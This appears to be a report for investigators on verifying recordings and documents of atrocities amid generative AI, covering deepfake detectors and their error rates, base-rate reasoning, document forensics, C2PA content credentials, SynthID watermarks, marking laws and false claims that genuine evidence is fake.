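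The best of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash, still missed 40 per cent of the fakes. The general-purpose models also used clues outside the picture. When the researchers cropped away surrounding captions and watermarks, the share of fakes these models caught fell by an average of 13 percentage points. Some may also have been trained on the debunked images, so they will probably do worse when an investigator has a new image with no caption. However, the researchers limited how long the models could reason, and the models might have done better with a higher limit.

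Video detectors have fallen behind newer generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 2,420 clips of a person speaking in public, made with seven recent generators. The best detector had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.90 on an older set of fakes. Retraining it on clips from one new generator raised its AUC above 0.93 for three commercial generators but did not help with a fourth. Retraining it on a different generator brought little or no overall gain, so retraining is not a reliable remedy.

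### Poor copies, other languages and other faces

WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force since March 2023. The force connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with forensic specialists, and WITNESS says it has handled suspected fakes from countries including Sudan, Ukraine, Venezuela and Georgia. WITNESS (2025) reports that detectors do very well when one person speaks clearly to a camera without background noise, but that such files are the exception. Small edits can also change a detector's result. WITNESS staff lowered the resolution of a famous deepfake of Barack Obama and cut off the end, and a detector then classified it as "not a deepfake", according to the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*.

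A poor copy of a genuine file can also look fake to a detector. *REALIS* (2026) tested 35 detectors and found that even mild processing sharply reduced their performance, mainly because they began to flag real images as fake. This error matters most to witnesses, whose footage usually reaches investigators in compressed form. However, Lin and colleagues found that further compression and blurring made little difference to most detectors, probably because the test files had already been through social media.

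There is clearer evidence that detectors' accuracy varies with language than with skin colour or ethnicity. In Chandra and colleagues' test, retrained audio detectors were about 7 per cent less accurate on speech in languages other than English. Background music reduced accuracy by 18 per cent and made the detectors miss many more fakes, so a forger can make a fake much harder to detect by adding music. For images, the researchers found no significant difference by skin colour, but the detectors did so badly overall that a difference would have been hard to see. Miyachi and Uys's detector had an AUC of 0.99 on one kind of face swap in celebrity portraits and 0.77 on the same kind in FairFace, a collection designed to balance ethnic groups. They think low resolution explains some of that gap, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ethnicity.

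### What people can see unaided

Shykula and colleagues also showed muted five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 52.6 per cent of the new AI-generated clips as fake and 76 per cent of the genuine ones as real. Their average accuracy across the two kinds was about 64 per cent, better than guessing but of little use for judging a single video. On two sets of older fakes, volunteers had spotted 70 to 75 per cent.

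Volunteers could not tell the best fakes from real footage. One generator starts from a genuine frame, and volunteers thought 75 per cent of its clips were real, almost exactly the rate for genuine clips. Automated detectors caught that generator's clips comparatively easily, so the clips contained traces that people could not see. The volunteers might have done better with sound or with clips longer than five seconds.

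### What a detector's flag is worth

Suppose an archive receives 10,000 files and 2 per cent of them are fake. Its detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine files. Most people would guess that a flagged file is probably fake. The counts show otherwise, and compressed files, for which the detector might catch 60 per cent and wrongly flag 15 per cent, are worse:

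| | Good copies | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged, of 200 | 180 | 120 |
| Genuine files flagged, of 9,800 | 490 | 1,470 |
| All flagged files | 670 | 1,590 |
| Share of flagged files that are fake | 27% | under 8% |

Genuine files outnumber fakes by 49 to 1, so the detector flags more genuine files than fakes, even though it catches most of the fakes and wrongly flags only a small share of the genuine files. An archive that deleted every flagged file would destroy 490 genuine records to remove 180 fakes.

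The likelihood ratio separates what the test contributes from how common fakes are. It is the probability of a result if the file is fake, divided by its probability if the file is genuine. For a flag on a good copy, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds that the file is fake from 1 to 49 before the test to 18 to 49, a probability of 27 per cent. For a flag on a compressed copy, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4, and the odds become 4 to 49. If the file came from an account whose pictures are fake half the time, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a flag on a good copy raises the probability to 95 per cent.

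Applying the same arithmetic to four systems in Yu and colleagues' test shows how much detectors differ:

| System | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance that a flagged file is fake, if 2% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 | 44% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 12 | 19% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 | 3% |
| PGC | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.1 | 2% |

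FakeVLM caught more fakes than any other system, but it also flagged half of the genuine photographs, so a flag from it is almost no evidence that an image is fake. Judging a detector requires both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, which users can request from the maker, measured on files like the one in question. Free tools can have high error rates too. In an audit for the company NewsGuard, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), five leading tools together labelled 13 per cent of authentic images AI-generated, and one of them labelled 40 per cent that way.

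An examiner can multiply the likelihood ratios from independent checks. Suppose a flagged compressed picture has odds of 4 to 49 of being fake, and an examiner finds that its shadows do not share a light source. If this happens with 30 per cent of fakes and, because of measuring errors, 1 per cent of genuine pictures, the likelihood ratio is 30. The odds become 120 to 49, a 71 per cent probability that the picture is fake. Suppose the examiner instead finds a second photographer's picture of the same scene from another angle. If such a picture exists for 20 per cent of genuine pictures and 0.1 per cent of fakes, the ratio is 1 to 200, and the probability that the flagged picture is fake falls to about 0.04 per cent.

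The figures for shadows and second photographers are only illustrations, and real examiners often have to estimate them. Multiplying them also works only when the checks fail for different reasons. Two detectors that depend on the same fine detail will tend to misjudge the same compressed file, so counting both flags would count the same evidence twice. Combining different kinds of systems helps more. In Yu and colleagues' test, Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten specialised detectors missed.

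### The photograph of a burned child

On 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas led an attack on Israel, the Israeli prime minister's office published photographs that it said showed babies murdered and burned by Hamas. Someone ran one of the photographs, which showed a small charred body, through a free detector called AI or Not, and the tool labelled it AI-generated. A screenshot of the result drew millions of views on X.

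Forensic specialists disagreed. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that the picture's straight lines were straight and its shadows consistent, and saw no sign of AI generation. Meanwhile, a faked version with a puppy in place of the body circulated, and some people presented it as the original.

The photograph had passed through a social media platform, so the figures for compressed copies apply better. On those figures, the flag should have raised an initial suspicion of 2 per cent to less than 8 per cent. Farid's examination then counted against that suspicion, but it could not show who the child was or how the child had died.

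### Ink, paper and handwriting

Examiners of paper documents check whether each material existed on the claimed date. They analyse ink and glue chemically and test paper for fibres and whitening agents. They compare typefaces with those of machines in use at the time, and look for a typewriter's damaged letters in other documents from the same office. In 1983 German laboratories showed that the Adolf Hitler diaries were forged, partly by finding a whitener in the paper that manufacturers adopted only after the war.

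Anne Frank's diary went through a much longer examination. She wrote it in hiding in Amsterdam between 1942 and 1944 and died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp in 1945. Holocaust deniers later claimed that her father, Otto Frank, had forged it. In 1980 West Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office examined the manuscripts for a Hamburg court that was trying a man over such claims. In a four-page report, the office stated that some corrections on the loose sheets were in ballpoint ink, which had been on the market only since 1951. It did not specify the number or location of these corrections. The magazine *Der Spiegel* publicised the finding, and deniers have repeated it ever since.

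Otto Frank died that year and left the manuscripts to the Dutch state institute for war documentation, which asked the national forensic laboratory to examine them. The laboratory found that the paper, the glue and the fibres in the binding were all types available when Anne was writing. Most of the text was in a fountain-pen ink containing iron, which was common during the war. Inks with little or no iron replaced it after 1950. Examiners also compared the handwriting with letters and cards she had sent before going into hiding, and concluded that she had written the diary.

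They found ballpoint writing on only two slips of paper that somebody had left among the loose sheets, and the handwriting was not hers. A man in Hamburg later wrote that his mother had written the slips while helping with a handwriting examination of the diary around 1960. In 2006 the German police office stated that its 1980 report gave no grounds for doubting the diary's authenticity.

A single sentence of the diary in ballpoint would have been powerful evidence of forgery. Old paper and old ink are weaker evidence of authenticity, since a forger after the war could have used leftover stock. The handwriting linked the pages to Anne. The history of the papers independently supported their authenticity, because Miep Gies, who had helped to hide the family, gathered them after the arrest and gave them to Otto Frank in 1945. The 1980 report also shows why an examiner must record the exact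 position of every finding. Otherwise, nobody could tell a later note from a correction to the text.

### Documents that exist only as files

A prison register in a spreadsheet has no ink or paper to test, and a copy can be identical to the original, so the examiner starts with the structure of the file. A PDF may record the program that produced it and contain the fonts it uses, as well as the earlier version if somebody has edited it. A Word file can keep the dates of its creation and last change. A font released after the date on an order counts heavily against the order's authenticity. Two signatures that match pixel for pixel suggest that somebody pasted in a picture, since nobody signs twice in exactly the same way. However, many offices use stored signatures legitimately, so the examiner has to know the office's usual practice.

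Anyone can defeat these tests by printing and scanning the document, or by sharing a screenshot of it, because the new file's metadata describes the scanner or phone. A forger can also retype the text on a computer with its clock set back. Generative AI makes it easy to imitate the wording of an official order, and short, formulaic texts contain very little that software can use to try to recognise AI writing.

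Examiners therefore rely more on the systems that produced and stored the file. Many mail servers add a digital signature to each email they send, and an examiner with the complete message and the server's public key can confirm that nobody has altered the signed parts since. A genuine order should also have left traces with its recipients, in backups or in later reports that refer to it. If a leaked register lists 300 prisoners, investigators can compare its numbering with other documents from the same prison and ask families about names and dates that had never been public. A forger could quickly invent 300 plausible entries but would not know what those families would say.

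## Reading content credentials and watermarks

Content Credentials are signed statements about a file's origin and edits, which a camera, an editing program or an AI tool can attach to photographs, videos, sound recordings and PDFs. They use the same technique as a mail server's signature, which can show that nobody has altered an email since the server sent it. A watermark is a signal that software hides in the picture or sound itself. Companies now put watermarks mainly into the output of their AI tools, so finding one usually means that such a tool has processed the file. Anyone can check for either in seconds, but the result is harder to interpret, especially when the checker finds nothing.

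### How a credential works

The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The current version, 2.4, dates from April 2026.

Suppose that the neighbour who filmed the shooting at the Velin bridge had owned a phone that supports the standard. At the end of the recording, the phone would do the following:

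1. Write statements about the video, for example that a camera of this model created it at 4:31 p.m. on 3 May.
2. Compute a hash of the video, say 3e9a, and add it to the statements, which ties them to this video and no other.
3. List the hashes of all the statements in a short summary, which C2PA calls the claim.
4. Sign the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the phone.
5. Attach a certificate that identifies the signer and contains the matching public key.

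Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. If somebody changed the time to 9 a.m., that statement would no longer match its hash in the claim. Changing the claim as well would break the signature. The person could sign everything again with a different key, but the certificate would then name a different signer.

A company called a certificate authority issues a certificate confirming whose key it is. Browsers use the same system to check that a website is genuine. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts, and another of services that issue time-stamps. A time-stamp is a signed confirmation from outside the phone that the credential existed at a given moment, which is useful because the phone's clock may be wrong. A device without a connection can get a time-stamp later, provided its certificate has not yet expired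 (C2PA, 2025). A witness filming during an internet shutdown would depend on that option.

If a translator later subtitles the neighbour's video in software that supports the standard, the software writes a new credential that lists the original video as the source. The subtitled file does not contain the original, so a checker cannot recompute the original's hash and has to rely on the software's record that the original's credential was intact when the translator opened it. Investigators therefore still need the original.

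A signature certifies only which key signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. The signature does not make the statements true. The core standard does not cover personal identity, so the credential would not name the neighbour. It also could not show whether the gunmen were soldiers or militiamen.

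### What a checker sees

Several free websites read credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes a "valid" credential, which is intact but may come from an unlisted signer, from a "trusted" one, whose signer is on the trust list. A checker would give these results for different versions of the Velin video:

| What happened to the video | Result |
|---|---|
| The neighbour sends the original file | Trusted, with the signer, device and time |
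| An activist's home-made app signs it | Valid, but the signer is not on the trust list |
| Someone paints a badge onto a sleeve and leaves the credential in place | Invalid, because the hash no longer matches |
| The translator adds subtitles in supporting software | Trusted, with the edit and the source video listed |
| A channel posts it on a messaging app that strips metadata | No credential found |

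A forger would probably delete the original credential from the badge video, because the result would then be "no credential found", the same as for an innocent upload. An invalid credential is therefore more likely to come from careless editing or a damaged file than from a skilled forgery.

### The Nikon that signed a picture it had not taken

In August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6III camera with a provenance function that complied with the standard, and presented it as protection against falsified images. Adam Horshack, a photographer with two of these cameras, switched the function on in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" and then moved its memory card to the first. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the weakness was in the multiple exposure mode,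 which combines a picture already on the card with a new one. The camera signed the combined image, although most of it came from the other camera.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September and apologised, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out. Horshack also got his camera to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

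Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking a certificate marks it as no longer valid, but this works only if verification tools check whether it has been revoked. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that other verification sites still accepted the false images.

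Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that Adobe's checker still reported the signature on one of Horshack's AI images as valid months after Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Another site, Verifieddit, reported the same signature as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, to protect privacy.

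The cryptography worked, but the camera signed an image without checking that its own sensor had captured it. Revoking the certificate can also cast doubt on every genuine photograph the camera signed with it.

### Dates, positions and expired certificates

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one at the US National Security Agency, found weaknesses in how content credentials protect the time and location of a recording, which investigators of atrocities care about. An attacker could replace a time-stamp without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the GPS position in a part of the file that the signature did not cover, because the standard lets makers leave such data removable for privacy. When the researchers changed the position, the verification site for the capture app ProofMode displayed the false one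 without a warning.

Credentials can also expire. A picture from a test by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA uses time-stamps to let a credential stay valid after its certificate expires, but not every device obtains one, and a war crimes trial may open decades after the killing. An archive should therefore check a credential on the day the file arrives and save the result and the name of the checker with the archive's own hash of the file.

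The two sides also disagree about the programme under which C2PA lists products as conforming to the standard. C2PA calls a listing an independent signal that a product works correctly and meets a minimum level of security. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the programme relies largely on makers' own reports and that nobody examines the source code. They think journalists and courts should not yet rely on credentials. They say that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns.

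Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, accept part of this criticism. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results and that devices need a protected area of hardware for signing. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, certificates can record how secure the signing device is, but there is no settled way yet for checking tools to show this to the public. Investigators can still use credentials by comparing the stated time and place with shadows, maps and other recordings, as they would with a caption.

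### Cameras, AI tools and platforms

Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to attach credentials, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Dream machine* (2026) reports that most major camera makers supported the standard by late 2025. This does not mean that all their models support it, or that the phones most witnesses carry do. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

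Many AI tools now attach content credentials to their output. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made test images and videos with ten popular tools on 21 September 2026. Files from Gemini, OpenAI, Grok, Adobe, CapCut and Runway carried credentials that a checker could read. Meta AI added only ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit. Kling AI and HappyHorse added ordinary metadata and a visible mark, and Luma added only a visible mark.

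Platforms are the weak link. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine that say they read credentials or similar marks to label AI content, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested this by uploading their 17 files, 15 of which carried machine-readable signals, to the platforms that would accept them, and looking again after 24 hours:

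| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

That is 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 per cent. TikTok and YouTube both say they read credentials, yet neither labelled the files from OpenAI, which carried credentials. The result is still better than an earlier test in 2026, when Instagram labelled only 14 per cent. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only in a post's description, one or two clicks away.

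When the researchers downloaded their files again, the platforms had removed most of the original signals. Only the marks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read generally survived. TikTok attached new credentials with its own AI label, and YouTube did so for some files. A clip saved from one platform and posted on another will therefore usually lack the record of its history.

The experiment used only AI-made files, mostly of one simple scene, a person walking down a street. It did not test how platforms treat a witness's signed video. The processing that strips an AI tool's credential would probably strip a camera's as well. LinkedIn and YouTube do display some credentials, and the US military's picture service, DVIDS, lets visitors inspect the credentials on its images.

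The researchers also searched public posts for words such as "war" and "flood" and examined a sample by hand. Only a third of the deepfakes they identified on such subjects carried a platform label, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The figure is a rough estimate because the sample was small and judging by eye is unreliable.

### How a watermark works

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is the most widely used hidden watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes its two neural networks. The encoder changes many pixels in a finished picture very slightly, and the decoder estimates whether the encoder has marked a picture. During training, the developers compress, crop, rotate and recolour the marked pictures. Training penalises the networks when the decoder misses a mark or reports one that is not there, and when the mark becomes visible.

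The mark can also carry a short message, for instance to distinguish one service from another. The version that Google offers to partners hides 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 1,900 pixels per bit, so the message can survive the loss of many pixels. A longer message or a fainter mark is easier to lose, but a stronger mark is easier to see.

Google had used its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that OpenAI would add SynthID to images made with ChatGPT, Codex and its API, alongside the credentials it already attached. OpenAI extended this to audio on 31 July. On 5 October it extended its provenance work to text in the EU, to comply with the AI Act. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found SynthID in an image made with Runway.

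OpenAI's website can check images, sound files and PDFs, but only for OpenAI's signals. If it finds none, the result is inconclusive. Google Lens and the Gemini app can read Google's mark, SynthID. Gemini reads the mark when asked to look for SynthID, but not when asked whether a picture looks real.

 

Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Russian Soldiers Alongside Ukrainian POWs With Nazi-Related Chest Tattoos* (2026) examined a picture that an X account had posted on 5 December. OpenAI's tool detected a SynthID watermark in it. The tattoos also lay flat instead of following the curves of the men's bodies, and one swastika had a closed arm.

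### How reliable the mark is

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of ordinary change. They set the decoder to wrongly report a mark in 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures. At that setting, it found 99.98 per cent of the marks after changes of random strength and 99.72 per cent after the most severe ones.

In the earlier example, an archive receives 10,000 files, of which 200 are fake. If 50 of the fakes came from Google's tools, the decoder would, at these rates, find all 50 and wrongly report a mark in about 10 of the other 9,950 files. About 83 per cent of its reports would be right, compared with 27 per cent for the AI detector. But it would miss the 150 fakes from other tools, while the detector would catch 180 of the 200.

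These are Google's figures for its own product, and they concern everyday changes. The upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues gives some independent support, since the marks generally survived being uploaded to the platforms. But people can also deliberately remove or forge marks, and Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible. Some of the people who fabricate evidence of atrocities have a state's resources, and Young and colleagues expect that such attackers could defeat both credentials and watermarks.

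### Marked pictures of real events

In March 2026 a sharp photograph circulated that seemed to show an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man, moments after parachuting from his jet. Several media outlets published it. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand, and AFP's fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in the file.

A fact-checker who stopped there would have called the scene a fake, but Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, describe further evidence that it was real. A video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, and satellite images confirmed its location. Reports from that day said Kuwait had shot down three American warplanes by mistake. AFP also found an earlier copy of the photograph on Telegram, identical but blurred, and used its tools to judge that copy real. Someone had probably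 used Google's AI to sharpen it, adding false detail to the pilot's face and hands.

The SynthID check gave the same result for the picture of the blaze near Erbil airport, but the alteration was more serious. In the original, the fire and column of smoke are far smaller and the colours are duller. The watermark was accurate in both cases, since Google's AI had processed both pictures, but it could not show that a face had been sharpened in one and the fire enlarged in the other.

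Sometimes nobody finds an original image. After an earthquake killed more than 800 people in Afghanistan in August 2025, five British news organisations published night scenes of ruined buildings that carried SynthID watermarks, according to Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025). The forensic specialist Hany Farid thought AI had most likely generated the images entirely, but Full Fact could not rule out that parts were real. Google had told Full Fact, about an earlier picture, that it could not determine how, or how much, someone had used AI.

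Young and colleagues describe how someone could discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial AI edit to it, so that a crude checker labels the whole picture as AI-generated. Deniers could then present the marked copy as proof that the event never happened. Checkers can reduce this danger by showing which area was edited, with a small version of the original beside it. Investigators can look for an older copy without the mark, as AFP did.

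### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted credential from a camera | A listed signer vouched for these statements, and the protected parts of the file have not changed since | Whether the scene was staged, and whether someone misused the camera |
| Trusted credential from an AI tool | The tool made or edited the file | How much it changed, unless the credential records this |
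| No credential | Almost nothing | Everything the other checks cover |
| Watermark found | An AI tool that uses the mark very probably processed the file | Whether it invented the scene or altered a real picture |
| No watermark found | The checker found no readable mark of the kind it looks for | Whether another tool made the file, or somebody removed the mark |

A file can also contain both a camera's credential and an AI watermark. Both checks may then pass, even though their results contradict each other. In that case, the investigator should ask for the original rather than believe whichever result came first.

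### Laws that require marking

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and a four-month grace period for systems already on the market has just ended. Companies that provide generators must mark their output in a machine-readable form. People who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this visibly, unless they act in a purely personal capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this exemption could cover many social media users. In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission counts a picture as a deepfake even if what it resembles never existed, as long as it plausibly could have. A realistic video of an invented massacre would qualify. Adding or removing an object counts as manipulation, but cropping and colour adjustment do not.

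A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels as one measure the largest platforms can take against systemic risks, but does not require them. China and California also require marking. China's rules require both visible labels and marks in the metadata. In 2025, California extended its law beyond AI companies to cover large platforms from 2027 and makers of cameras and phones from 2028.

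Most of these duties fall on companies and professional users who can be found and fined. An intelligence service or a militia can ignore these duties and run a freely available model on its own computers. Marks will therefore be most common on fakes made carelessly, for money or out of sympathy, and least common on those a government makes to accuse its enemy. Because of these laws, genuine war photographs sharpened with AI will also carry marks. Investigators will be able to identify many fakes quickly, but the laws give them no reason to trust an unmarked picture.

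### Witnesses without new phones

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues that platforms should focus on "fingerprinting real media" instead of trying to identify AI content. The case for this is strong, because honest witnesses have a reason to want marks that forgers have reason to avoid. A credential made at the Velin bridge on 3 May would have covered the day before the investigator's custody log began. Anyone who called the video AI-generated would have had to explain how a forger got a phone to sign it. C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence and sends the signed video to an organisation, which removes identifying details with software that records the change.

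The objection is that people without such phones will be disbelieved. This could happen even if nobody intends it.

Anyone can delete a credential. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that checkers can therefore deter deletion only by treating a missing credential as suspicious in itself. Every file that never had a credential would then be suspect too.

C2PA's advice on media without credentials is inconsistent. Its explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust such media, and adds that the standard should not create a two-tier system. Its July 2026 guidance tells organisations to treat content with "missing or invalid" credentials cautiously, which puts an ordinary phone video in the same class as a file that fails the check. Young and colleagues warn that as credentials spread, the public may grow sceptical of anything without them, and mention citizens' recordings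 of atrocities as a case that needs other evidence. Dashti (2026) argues in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* that a missing credential cannot be enough to rule out evidence that witnesses in a war collect on ordinary devices.

How strongly a missing credential suggests that a file is fake depends on how many genuine files have one. Suppose that fakes never carry a trusted camera credential. If only 1 per cent of genuine files reach the archive with one, then 100 per cent of fakes and 99 per cent of genuine files arrive without one. The likelihood ratio, which is the first percentage divided by the second, is 1.01, so a missing credential is almost worthless as evidence. If 90 per cent of genuine files one day arrive with a credential, the ratio will rise to 10, and a missing credential will be some evidence of a fake.

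But that 90 per cent would be an average over everyone who sends files. In a village where people use old phones and share videos through messaging apps, perhaps 5 per cent of genuine files would keep a credential, and the ratio would be 1.05. If an archive began with a 2 per cent suspicion of a villager's video, finding no credential should leave that suspicion at about 2 per cent. Applying the general ratio of 10 would raise it to 17 per cent, only because the villager owned an old phone.

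Free capture apps can narrow the gap for people who know about them before the violence starts and can use them safely. They cannot help with existing recordings, such as those the Syrian Archive has saved, so investigators have to rely on the source, the place, the time and other people's recordings.

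## Responding when real evidence is called fake

People accused on the basis of a genuine recording can claim that AI made it, without disputing its location, shadows or custody log. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2018), two American law professors, called the advantage this gives them the liar's dividend. Deepfakes were best known at the time for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, but Chesney and Citron reasoned that some of the most dangerous lies are denials, and that deepfakes would help people deny the truth.

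A liar could forge a recording that contradicts the accusation, such as a false alibi, but an examiner may expose the forgery. The liar could instead call the genuine recording a deepfake, which gives examiners no forgery to expose. This works only if the public knows that convincing fakes exist. Chesney and Citron therefore conclude in *Deep Fakes* that the "liar's dividend", the benefit liars gain from such denials, grows as people learn more about the danger.

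A denial can succeed even if experts later refute it. Whoever ordered a killing usually benefits when other people do nothing, such as when a foreign minister postpones sanctions or an editor leaves out the picture. A few days of uncertainty is enough for this, even if they don't believe the denial, and a careful refutation often takes longer. Alimardani and Rigot call this an "interval of doubt". Dashti makes a similar point about trials, where a denial may help the accused without persuading the judges.

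### Analyses that only look scientific

On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the scene for the Student News Network, an outlet tied to the Iranian state, and newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph* published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted copies covered in coloured patches, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. The user called the patches "heatmaps" and concluded that the photographs were "very likely all AI-generated images".

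In image forensics, a heatmap colours the areas that software flags as irregular. anlen and Alimardani showed these heatmaps to two specialists. Nikos Sarris, a researcher in media verification, said the colours did not mark any meaningful flaw. He added that tools for detecting fully AI-generated images usually assess the image as a whole, whereas maps of suspicious areas are more typical of tests for pasted edits. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of media, thought that AI had generated the heatmaps themselves. Their legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

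The specialists discredited the accusation, but the photographers provided better evidence that the photographs were genuine. Kouchari posted the original and edited versions side by side on Instagram. Both showed the same young man, elderly man and girl in pyjamas in identical positions, with flat natural light in the original and heavy processing in the edited version. Another photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed different victims in the same place seconds later, from a different position. The same agencies, Parspix and Abaca, distributed both men's pictures, so a sceptic could suspect collusion, but two matching sets of pictures are harder to fabricate than one.

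People had some reason to be suspicious. The heavy editing made the pictures look unnatural, and the photographer worked for a state-affiliated outlet. Abaca had also distributed the SalamPix fakes. Kouchari wrote that even the raw photographs would not persuade people who wanted to blame AI. His post received 615 likes before he deleted it.

On 9 March *The New York Times* published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be supreme leader. An X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the picture was fake and posted an error level analysis as proof. The journalist Craig Silverman found that the account had tested a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's interface still around the picture, so the analysis could not show whether the photograph was fake.

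The account also posted a "normal map". Designers of 3D graphics use normal maps to record which way each part of a surface faces, so that a computer can light it. Software that makes one from a flat photograph only converts changes in brightness into colours. Silverman calls such displays "forensic cosplay". The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented ordinary compression, but by then the thread had spread widely among Iranians abroad. It drew more than 600,000 views.

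The crowd picture does not show an atrocity, but the same trick would work on a picture that does. Readers can test this kind of analysis by asking for the exact file and running the same tool on an undisputed photograph from the same website. If the tool produces similar colours on that photograph, they are not evidence that the disputed picture is fake.

### Planted flaws and odd details

Some accusers point to a visible flaw in an image. A picture of an injured man in Gaza, for example, seemed fake because it showed him with a third leg. Unknown people had used AI in April 2024 to add the leg to a genuine photograph from Al Shifa Hospital. Open-source analyst Tal Hagin traced the picture back to the unaltered photograph, showing that the flaw existed only in the copy. The altered version continued to circulate.

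Sympathisers may do similar damage without intending to. After federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, people shared an AI-enhanced picture, based on real footage, that was clearer and more dramatic than the original. According to WITNESS (2026), sharing it helped to discredit the authentic evidence. Sam Gregory, the organisation's director, said that in such cases "you just need to cast doubt".

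An accuser may even claim that the witness does not exist. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. In May 2025 a Bluesky account with more than 20,000 followers pointed to the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on his blanket and suggested that an AI tool had garbled them. Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, but the accusations continued.

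*The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) describes the technology site Gizmodo's checks on Ismail. On a video call, he walked around his room and showed the view from the window. He also sent his Palestinian identity document and pictures of where he was staying, and the fundraising site GoFundMe said it had verified his campaign. His mother had bought the blanket in the picture at a local market before the war. Mass-produced textiles often carry misspelt English as decoration, so strange lettering is weak evidence against a picture from Gaza. Another genuine photograph from Gaza shows a woman's sandal with a panda logo and the words "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI".

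The accuser withdrew the claim but remained sceptical, and would not give Novak a real name. The accuser also had a good explanation for the error, which was that people who see synthetic pictures half the time come to assume that half of all pictures are synthetic. If garbled lettering is four times as common in fakes as in genuine pictures, the lettering on the blanket raises an initial suspicion of 50 per cent to 80 per cent, but raises one of 2 per cent to less than 8 per cent.

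### What experiments have found

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In two of the experiments, some participants read about the incident and others watched a video of it. The researchers then invented a reply from the politician. One version claimed that the story was false and that it was hard to know what to believe. Another called the story false and blamed political opponents. A comparison group saw no reply.

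The table gives the gain in support compared with silence, for the two experiments that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

| Reply | Against a written report | Against a video |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021, uncertainty | 0.19 | No clear gain |
| February 2021, blaming opponents | 0.15 | No clear gain |
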